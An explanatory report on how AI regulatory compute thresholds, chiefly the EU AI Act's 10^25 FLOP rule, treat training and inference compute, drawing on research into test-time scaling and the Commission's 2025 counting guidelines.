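# Counting inference-time compute in AI regulatory thresholds

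## Training compute, inference compute and why laws count only the first

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in AI law. If training a model takes more operations than that, its developer takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations and presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk". In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, set it ten times higher, at 10^26.

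A model keeps using compute after its release, because every answer requires some. Many models also do better on hard problems when they compute for longer before answering, so part of a model's ability now depends on how people run it. The thresholds leave out this compute, known as inference compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the AI Act, the executive order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them bases a duty on inference compute. Some researchers want the law to add a rule that does, called an inference trigger. It could count several quite different quantities, all simple enough to calculate by hand.

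### Operations, parameters and tokens

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A count of FLOP measures work done and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the count to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, some 53,000 of these chips would need a week to reach 10^25 FLOP. In practice they would need longer. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chips typically run at 30 to 50 per cent of top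 speed during training and at roughly 10 per cent when serving a model to the public.

A language model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that together determine its output. It takes in and produces text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Training begins with pre-training, a very large run in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text and software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Post-training follows. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. Training compute is all the FLOP used to produce the model before release. Inference is running the finished model to get output, and inference compute is the FLOP this takes.

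### Two rules of thumb

Both of the standard estimates go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes through a model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter. Inference needs only this forward pass. Training needs a backward pass as well, to work out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. Two plus four makes six:

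- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. The training formula for such a model should also use the active count.

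Neither formula is exact. Kaplan and colleagues dropped a term that grows with the length of text a model has in view. The term was small for their texts, which ran to 1,024 tokens, but it is harder to ignore when someone uploads a whole book. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training, gives a range of 5 to 8 for the training factor and uses 6 as its baseline. Using 8 instead of 6 raises an estimate by a third, which matters to a developer only if the model is already close to the threshold.

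Regulators use much the same arithmetic. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models have an annex with two methods for estimating training compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports two of the Commission's examples. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is six times the product of those two numbers. A smaller model that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what those chips could have done at full speed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model on the scale the thresholds target, has 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. It comes to roughly 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

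Training happens once, while inference goes on for as long as people use the model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds the two formulas to get a lifetime total. Under this total, inference compute overtakes training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training.

### Per-task compute, aggregate compute and inference inside training

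People who argue about "inference compute" often mean different things by it. One meaning is per-task inference compute, the FLOP used for a single piece of work, from a one-line reply to an agent run, in which a model works through a job in many steps. A model with 100 billion active parameters, which is what Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's GPT-4o, would use 2 × 100 billion × 10,000, or 2 × 10^15, FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. That length is unusual for a chat reply but ordinary for a reasoning model, the type that developers train to write out long intermediate reasoning before answering. About 5 billion such answers would equal the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A single answer is therefore almost ten orders of magnitude below the threshold, and the gap narrows slowly as jobs get longer.

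| Work by a model with 100 billion active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Number that equals 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat reply | 500 | 10^14 | 100 billion |
| Long reasoned answer | 10,000 | 2 × 10^15 | 5 billion |
| Agent run | 1 million | 2 × 10^17 | 50 million |
| Large job shared among many agents | 1 billion | 2 × 10^20 | 50,000 |

Aggregate inference compute is the total used for all of a model's users over some period. If the same model writes a billion of those 10,000-token answers a day, it uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day and reaches 10^25 FLOP in five days.

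A billion a day is realistic. Epoch AI cites that many daily messages to ChatGPT in early 2025, though it assumed replies of only 500 tokens, which would take 100 days to total 10^25 FLOP. Volumes have grown a good deal since. eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, seven times as many as a year before. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that by October Google's API alone was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. That is about 46 trillion a day, against 10 trillion in the example. Google runs several models and does not publish their sizes, so outsiders cannot confidently convert these tokens into FLOP. If all the API traffic went through a model with 100 billion active parameters, it would take about 26 hours to reach 10^25 FLOP.

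The same limit therefore cannot work for both per-task compute, which measures how much work goes into one result, and aggregate compute, which depends mostly on how many people use the product. A per-task limit of 10^25 would catch nothing, because the model in the example would have to process 50 trillion tokens for one task, more than Google's interfaces handle in a day. An aggregate limit of 10^25 would catch any service that popular within a week, however routine its answers.

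Heavy aggregate use and long computation for each task can push training compute in opposite directions. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so a developer who expects heavy use does well to train a smaller model on more text. Sardana and colleagues consider a developer who wants the quality of a conventionally trained 30-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens. Lifetime compute is lowest for a model of 13.6 billion parameters with 2.84 times the training data. Its lifetime total is 28 per cent lower than the conventional model's, but its training compute is about 29 per cent higher, because 13.6 times 2.84 is 38.6, against 30. Expecting heavy use therefore pushes a developer up towards a training-compute threshold, whereas a developer who relies on long computation for each task may be able to stay below it.

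Some inference also happens before a model is finished. Developers use existing models to generate synthetic data, which is text for training other models. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens, and the developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and the training takes 6 × 10^22, so the inference uses more than three times as much compute as the training. Reinforcement learning also relies on inference. The model first generates an attempt, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and is then trained on it, at about 6. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten for training, generating the attempts takes 20 FLOP for every 6 used in training.

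Definitions of training compute differ in how much of the work before deployment they include. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts "synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" if they come before deployment, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Ansari's claim that the Act is silent on inference is therefore slightly too broad, since it holds only for inference after release. Researchers' estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, which leaves out a lot of computing, including earlier test runs. Epoch AI finds that final training runs make up less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

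Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning, they wrote, usually took around 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and up to about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Many companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a rule that included fine-tuning would require constant recounting. That practical problem remains, but the percentages date from 2024, before reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning became standard, so they are a weak basis for ignoring post-training now.

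### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make the fullest case for measuring training compute. Their main reason is that it tracks capability. Kaplan and colleagues, among others, have found in experiments that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute rises, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if misused. People will also use it more widely and rely on it more, so its failures could do more harm.

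Laws also count training compute for administrative reasons. It is a single number that a developer can easily calculate from the model's specifications or from records of chip use. It is hard to game, because a developer who cuts it while using the same methods ends up with a weaker model. It also rises with cost. Heim and Koessler estimated chip rental at about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

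Timing matters at least as much. Developers plan large training runs in advance and can estimate the compute before they start, so a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, while training is still under way. Aggregate inference compute can't serve as a first filter because nobody knows it before deployment, which is also why Heim and Koessler reject the number of users. Per-task compute isn't fixed in advance either, since it depends on what each user asks for and how long the operator lets the model run.

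Finally, outsiders can check training compute, at least in principle. The companies that rent out computing power can see how much a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model. Heim and Koessler describe this as an ideal and a possibility, not as a working inspection system. Checking also requires telling training from inference. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), that is possible now because the two leave different patterns of activity on the chips, but the difference may fade as the two grow more alike.

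The law-journal article considers using the compute of a single inference as an additional sign of capability and concludes that this may be impractical. Developers rarely publish the figures needed, new techniques keep reducing the compute needed for the same output, and researchers know less about how inference compute relates to capability than they do about training compute. The last reason is the most open to change, since experiments can settle how inference compute relates to capability.

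Heim and Koessler stress that training compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk". Training compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is loose, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can cope. They think the threshold should be an initial filter that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards a developer needs. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and only then carries out a full assessment. The Commission takes a similar view in its guidelines. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, quotes it as calling training compute an "imperfect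 proxy for generality and capabilities", though the most appropriate one for now.

As a filter, a threshold can tolerate many false alarms, because a harmless model that crosses it only means some tests and paperwork for its developer. Misses are worse, because a dangerous model below the threshold may not be examined further. Inference compute matters to this argument mainly because it could make misses more common. In 2024, Heim and Koessler allowed that pre-training might come to matter less, but they expected any such shift to be gradual and doubted that improvements after pre-training would let a model catch up with others that had orders of magnitude more training compute. Two years later, Ansari called the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", but would still keep the thresholds as a pre-screen.

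## How far inference compute can replace training compute

How often a training-compute threshold misses a dangerous model depends partly on how far inference compute can make up for a lack of training compute. The best-known estimate comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Ord imagined a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, whose operator gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute. It might then perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, which is ten times the American threshold. The figure follows from a rule of thumb:

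- effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10,000 times more inference is four orders of magnitude, and 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Experiments can test the rule's two assumptions, that the exchange rate is 0.7 and that it holds over a range as wide as four orders of magnitude.

### Ways to spend more compute on a task

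The simplest way is longer reasoning, which gives a model room to notice mistakes and start again where it went wrong.

A model can also attempt the same problem many times, and software can then select one of the answers. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right once in a hundred tries has a 63 per cent chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 500. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. They are also of little use without a good way to pick out a correct answer, such as a majority vote, a second model that scores answers, or an automatic test.

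Search applies the selection earlier, before solutions are complete. A process reward model rates each step, and software extends only the most promising partial solutions. Finally, many copies of a model can divide up a job as a team of agents, as in OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown of OpenAI argues that such methods now raise performance so much that a single benchmark score hides trends that matter for safety.

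### Early evidence, 2023 and 2024

Research on this trade-off predates reasoning models. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared five techniques, including repeated sampling and chain of thought (having a model reason in writing). They estimated that each technique could save about one order of magnitude of training compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of inference compute, or 1.5 for repeated sampling. Combining techniques might save only two or three orders of magnitude in total, because methods that work in similar ways interfere with each other. They made an exception for tasks where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm, such as writing a program that must pass a test. For these tasks, they thought a developer could usefully increase inference compute by six orders of magnitude to save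 three in training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their warning that techniques and domains vary too much for a precise general figure.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys*. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56 per cent, more than the 43 per cent that the best system then available fixed with one attempt. The software's own tests identified which repairs worked.

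On mathematics problems without such a test, by contrast, a hundredfold increase in compute barely improved the final answers. When Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 82.9 per cent of problems. With 10,000 attempts, the figure was 98.4 per cent. But the best selection method, out of majority voting and scoring models, picked the right answer for only 40.5 per cent of problems with 100 attempts and 41.4 per cent with 10,000.

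Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared extra inference with a larger model at equal total compute in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S* against a model about 14 times its size on school competition mathematics. The larger model needed about 14 times as much compute to pre-train and to run per token, and the smaller one could use the difference to revise its answers or search for better ones. If the developer expected few questions relative to the amount of pre-training data, the smaller model had a lot of extra compute for each question and often did better. Under heavier use, it still did better on easy questions but did worse on hard ones. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little.

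OpenAI brought the idea into a commercial product in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces the company's chart, which shows o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rising with both reinforcement-learning compute and inference compute. In December its successor, o3, was tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, announced that o3 scored 75.7 per cent within a $10,000 compute limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute (quoted in Willison, 2024), a gain of about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

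OpenAI had trained this version on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, so the score can't be attributed to inference compute alone. The Decoder later reported that the version of o3 OpenAI released in 2025 scored 41 per cent at its low compute setting and 53 per cent at medium. Since the December result, ARC Prize has treated cost as a required part of any reported score, and it published both o3's cost per task and its total cost.

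### A small model against a large one

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) gives the most direct demonstration that a model far below a threshold can beat one above it. The paper compares a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained with 1.62 × 10^23 FLOP (about a sixtieth of the European threshold), with Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.65 × 10^25 FLOP. The small model used sampling or search guided by a process reward model, while the large one wrote out its reasoning once per problem. The small model scored 75.6 per cent against 71.4 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 30.0 against 23.3 on the 2024 AIME.

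The small model also used less inference compute than the large one, 3.07 × 10^17 FLOP compared with 4.25 × 10^17. The formula of 2 FLOP per parameter per token implies that it generated roughly 100 times as many tokens, but used less than a hundredth as much compute on each.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The experiments covered only mathematics, and the margin on AIME was two questions out of 30. The FLOP comparison counts only the models that wrote the answers. It leaves out the scoring models, which had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, so some were much larger than the model they guided. The 405-billion-parameter model was also tested without search. Strong models gained less from search in these experiments. On MATH-500, search raised the score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 26.0 to 66.2 per cent, but that of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model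 only from 83.8 to 91.8 per cent.

### Current measurements and where they level off

By 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was giving models budgets of tens of millions of tokens for a single task. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests run with the security company Irregular. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Such gains can continue for a long time, but each takes twice as many additional tokens as the last.

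In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect of extra inference compute using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it can complete with a given reliability. At 80 per cent reliability, the best models' horizon on short hacking exercises rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. AISI had earlier found that horizons on these exercises doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that pace, a sevenfold rise takes about 13 months, so using twenty times the tokens raised the horizon by about as much as a year of progress would.

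The benefit of extra inference compute depends heavily on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AISI study with the widest range of subjects. They used the same simple set-up for each model, which allowed many answers to a problem and used software to summarise earlier work when the text grew too long. They compared scores at the compute budgets that published tests typically allow with scores at much larger budgets.

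| Benchmark | Token budget, usual to largest | Multiple | Average gain in points | Trend at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 625 | 0.3 | Flat for all models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 78 | 11.9 | Flat for most |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 10 | 11.7 | Newer models mostly rising |
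| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.4 | 1.3 | Rising for all |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 1.9 | 0.3 | Mixed |

The gains in software were small partly because published tests already allow large budgets there. When AISI instead raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25 per cent. The plateau was clearest on HealthBench, where hundreds of times more compute made almost no difference. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems.

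McFadyen and colleagues call their results a lower bound, because a more elaborate set-up might get better results from the same models. However, the scores overstate the models' performance in one respect, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which. The newest models in the table date from March 2026, and the performance of later models may level off only at higher amounts of inference compute.

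A model may also use many tokens simply because its task is long, which doesn't show that inference compute is replacing training compute. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute job to billions for a week's work. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes such cases from those where inference costs more relative to paying a human to do the same task. Only the second kind substitutes for better training.

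### Checkable answers

All these results fit the explanation that extra compute helps when there is a way to distinguish good work from bad. An agent writing a program can try something else if the program fails its test and stop once it passes. Medical advice comes with no such signal. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that the advantage of methods with a verifier over methods without one increases as the compute budget grows. Its experiments on mathematics with models of 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters support this.

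The AISI team tested the effect of feedback by telling models in half the runs whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Few people who ask a model a hard factual question could tell it whether its answer is correct, so the smaller gain is closer to ordinary use. The larger gain is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attempted break-in worked. Cyberattacks are therefore among the dangers most likely to grow with inference compute. Work that needs slow laboratory experiments should gain less.

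### Post-training sets the limit

A model must also be able to use the extra compute. Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune their models to revise and check answers, because even strong models of the time did this poorly. Models now routinely learn these skills through reinforcement learning on long reasoning. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the AISI study, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, levelled off early, while their successors mostly kept improving with more compute. For three of the newer models, one long attempt at these problems worked better than ten shorter ones with the same total budget, even when a success in any of the ten counted. Newer models also differ in pre-training, so the comparison doesn't show that post-training alone caused the improvement.

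Liu and colleagues' figures better separate the effects of training and search. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 13.3 per cent on AIME with one attempt at each problem. Search guided by a 72-billion-parameter scoring model raised that to 36.7 per cent. Another Qwen model of the same size, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 worked solutions from its much larger R1 model, scored 63.3 per cent without search and 83.3 per cent with it. On this test, training the model to reason at length raised the score more than search did, and the fine-tuned model also benefited from search.

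Such post-training can take little compute if a stronger model supplies the examples, but it can also take a great deal. Ord cites reports that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training, and puts the amount at around 10^26 FLOP. A threshold that counts post-training would cover a developer who uses that much, while the pre-training-only count that Heim and Koessler prefer would not.

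### Testing Ord's illustration

The exchange rate in Ord's rule holds up fairly well. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups public benchmark results by the models' estimated training compute. To reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the best models at around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while those at around 10^25 needed 111,300. The paper describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, which matches Ord's figure of 0.7 orders of training for one of inference. However, the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. At either rate, four orders of magnitude of inference would replace roughly three of training, as in the illustration.

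There is much weaker evidence that inference compute can keep replacing training compute at this rate over four orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison covers only one order of magnitude of training compute. In the same data, scores level off in every release period, and models with more training compute do better at every token budget. Epoch AI likewise finds that the trade-off works only over a limited span, "often a few orders of magnitude". Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and so has an interest in training compute remaining a good measure. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, the method that Villalobos and Atkinson expected to work over the longest range.

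Brown and colleagues tried using 10,000 times the compute of one attempt. On programming contest problems, with automatic tests to find the correct programs, the share that Google's Gemma-2B solved rose more than 300-fold, but only from 0.02 per cent to 7.1 per cent. Several models from another family, Pythia, solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts. Ord's example of a large increase in inference compute is o3, which used 10,000 times as much as o1-mini, but the two models were trained differently. The largest increase that ARC Prize reported for o3 alone was a factor of 172.

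The multiple also depends on the baseline. An AISI run of 50 million tokens uses 100,000 times as many tokens as a 500-token chat reply, though no model could do the same hacking task in 500 tokens. Multiplying AISI's earlier budget of 2.5 million tokens by 10,000 would mean 25 billion tokens for one task. Any rule that converts inference compute into training compute, such as the one Pistillo and Villalobos propose, has to define normal use.

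Ord's illustration therefore describes a favourable case, in which the task has checkable answers and the model has suitable post-training and a low baseline. The small Llama model came close to this case, overcoming a 225-fold gap in training compute on mathematics problems. A gain of three orders of magnitude is too high an estimate of what inference does for a model's abilities in general. A gain of one order is well supported on tests of reasoning, but on some other tasks the gain is close to nothing.

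In a later report, Ord softened the claim. He kept the example but said that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that inference scaling "complicates" threshold rules, whereas the first essay described it as "breaking" them. Developers can also give extra inference to their largest models, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training compute. This is a good reason to keep the thresholds, but a smaller model with a dangerous level of hacking skill would still be dangerous even if a larger model had more.

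The cost of inference limits how widely anyone can use the extra ability it provides. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. This makes a stolen or open-weight model less valuable to anyone who wants to run it on a large scale, because they must still pay for the inference. Inference is also easier than training to spread over many data centres, so governments would find it harder to track by monitoring the largest ones.

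This limit doesn't apply to someone who needs only a few answers, for instance to plan an attack. At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

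## The EU AI Act: inference counts before release and not after

The European Union's AI Act counts some inference compute towards its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It includes the compute a developer uses to generate training data for its next model, but not the compute a customer uses to run the finished model, even if the customer uses 50 million tokens trying to break into a network. Ord draws a similar distinction between inference during training and inference at deployment. The distinction is harder to apply than it looks, because whether the same work by the same model counts can depend on what the developer does with the output.

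### Article 51 and recital 111

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to these. If a developer used more than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP to train a model, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities unless the developer shows otherwise.

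A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. It can argue in its notification that the model isn't among the most advanced, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

The article refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training without defining it. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, partly explains the term, though recitals only guide courts in interpreting the articles and impose no duties of their own. It includes compute used for anything meant to make the model more capable before deployment, for example pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Inference used to generate synthetic data therefore counts toward the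 threshold, but inference used to serve customers does not, because it happens after deployment.

The European Commission set out the details in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, release is less of a cutoff than the recital suggests, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model from the start of the large pre-training run as part of one lifecycle, including further training after release. It expects developers who start below the threshold to keep a running total throughout. A model can therefore cross 10^25 FLOP a year after its release if the developer keeps training it, but serving it to customers adds nothing to the total.

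### What counts

The European Commission generally wants developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Compute that directly updates the parameters always counts, which covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the training steps of reinforcement learning. If the developer builds on existing parameters, for instance by merging two models or starting from an older one, the compute used to produce them also counts.

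A developer that trains a model on synthetic data the public can't access must count the inference compute used to generate that data, including any data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the ten.

This applies only to the 10^25 threshold. The Commission also uses 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but for that test it counts only compute that directly updates the parameters.

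The annex doesn't mention the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. They should count because they are private generated data and contribute to the model's capabilities. They can take far more compute than the training they support. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017 that learned entirely from games against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP of search, while training on that move took about 10^11, so inference accounted for more than 99 per cent of the compute. The Act wouldn't cover a program that only plays Go, but the provider of a language model trained in a similar way would have to count the search.

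### What doesn't count

Developers don't have to count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. The exclusion applies regardless of who made the data, so a developer who generates a dataset and publishes it before training on it appears not to have to count that compute. Few developers will want to give their rivals a useful dataset, but one whose compute total is just above the threshold might publish enough data to get below it.

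Evaluations and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) don't count either, as long as they are purely diagnostic. Counting this compute would give developers a reason to test less. The amounts are small anyway. A run of 50 million tokens, the largest budget in AISI's hacking tests, takes 10^19 FLOP on a model with 100 billion active parameters, so 10,000 such runs would add up to 1 per cent of the threshold.

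The exclusion for distillation leaves out much more. Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the output of a "parent" model. The new model's total includes the compute used to generate private data with the parent, but not the compute used to train the parent. For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 800,000 solutions from R1, which has 37 billion active parameters. If the solutions averaged 10,000 tokens, writing them took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Almost all of the compute behind the small model's gain in mathematics went into training R1.

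The European Commission excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. It doesn't say whether the compute used to run them counts. Erben and colleagues would include it if the auxiliary model's output feeds directly into training. Developers can also ignore calculations that chips repeat only to save memory.

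### The same 15 trillion tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 100 billion × 12 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^25. To get better training data, the developer had an older model of the same size generate 15 trillion tokens and kept the best 1.5 trillion, which are already among the 12 trillion. Generating all 15 trillion took 2 × 100 billion × 15 trillion, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and nine tenths of that went into text the developer never trained on. Counting this compute brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

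The older model could have produced 15 trillion tokens for other purposes, with very different results:

| Use of the 15 trillion tokens | FLOP that count | Total for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the best tenth, kept private | 3 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Training on the best tenth, published first | 0 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| A failed data experiment, with everything discarded | 0 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
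| Evaluations | 0 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Answers to customers | 0 | 7.2 × 10^24 |

The rules treat discarded data oddly. A developer who discards 90 per cent of a batch must count all the compute used to generate it, while one who discards the whole batch as a failed experiment counts none. The Commission's reasoning explains the difference, since a batch that yields no training data adds nothing to the model. But keeping a few good samples from a mostly useless batch can then push a developer near the threshold over it.

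Google's API handled 15 trillion tokens for customers about every eight hours in October 2026. If a developer later trains a model on some of its answers to customers, those answers become private generated data, and on a literal reading the compute that produced them should count towards that model. But the Commission's reason for including discarded samples doesn't apply here, because the developer would have generated the answers anyway. Recital 111 covers activities "intended" to improve a model, and answering customers has a different purpose.

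Erben and colleagues would leave out the 3 × 10^24 FLOP even when the developer keeps the data private. They would count generated data only if it depends on the current state of the model in training, as AlphaGo Zero's games did. A developer can store ordinary synthetic data and train other models on it, so Erben and colleagues regard making it as a separate process, much like collecting human text. They also point out that developers may not know how much compute went into data they got from elsewhere. UltraFeedback, a dataset of model answers with ratings, drew on 17 models, and the companies behind many of them don't disclose their compute. A rule that burdens developers who make their own data more than those who buy it would also be unfair.

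These difficulties are real, especially for bought data. But recital 111 explicitly names synthetic data generation, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this weighs against their proposal. The Commission's rule is closer to the text of the Act. It also counts compute that makes a model more capable and would otherwise go unrecorded.

### Estimates and the 30 per cent margin

The European Commission accepts either the formula used above or the hardware method, which multiplies the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the average share of that speed the chips reach. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, perform 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP in three weeks at 40 per cent of that speed. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by using less precise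 numbers.

The developer may use an estimate it believes is accurate within 30 per cent, but it must document its assumptions and report the figure to two significant digits. In the example it would report 1.0 × 10^25, and the true figure could be from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. The synthetic data makes up 29 per cent of the total, about the same as the permitted error.

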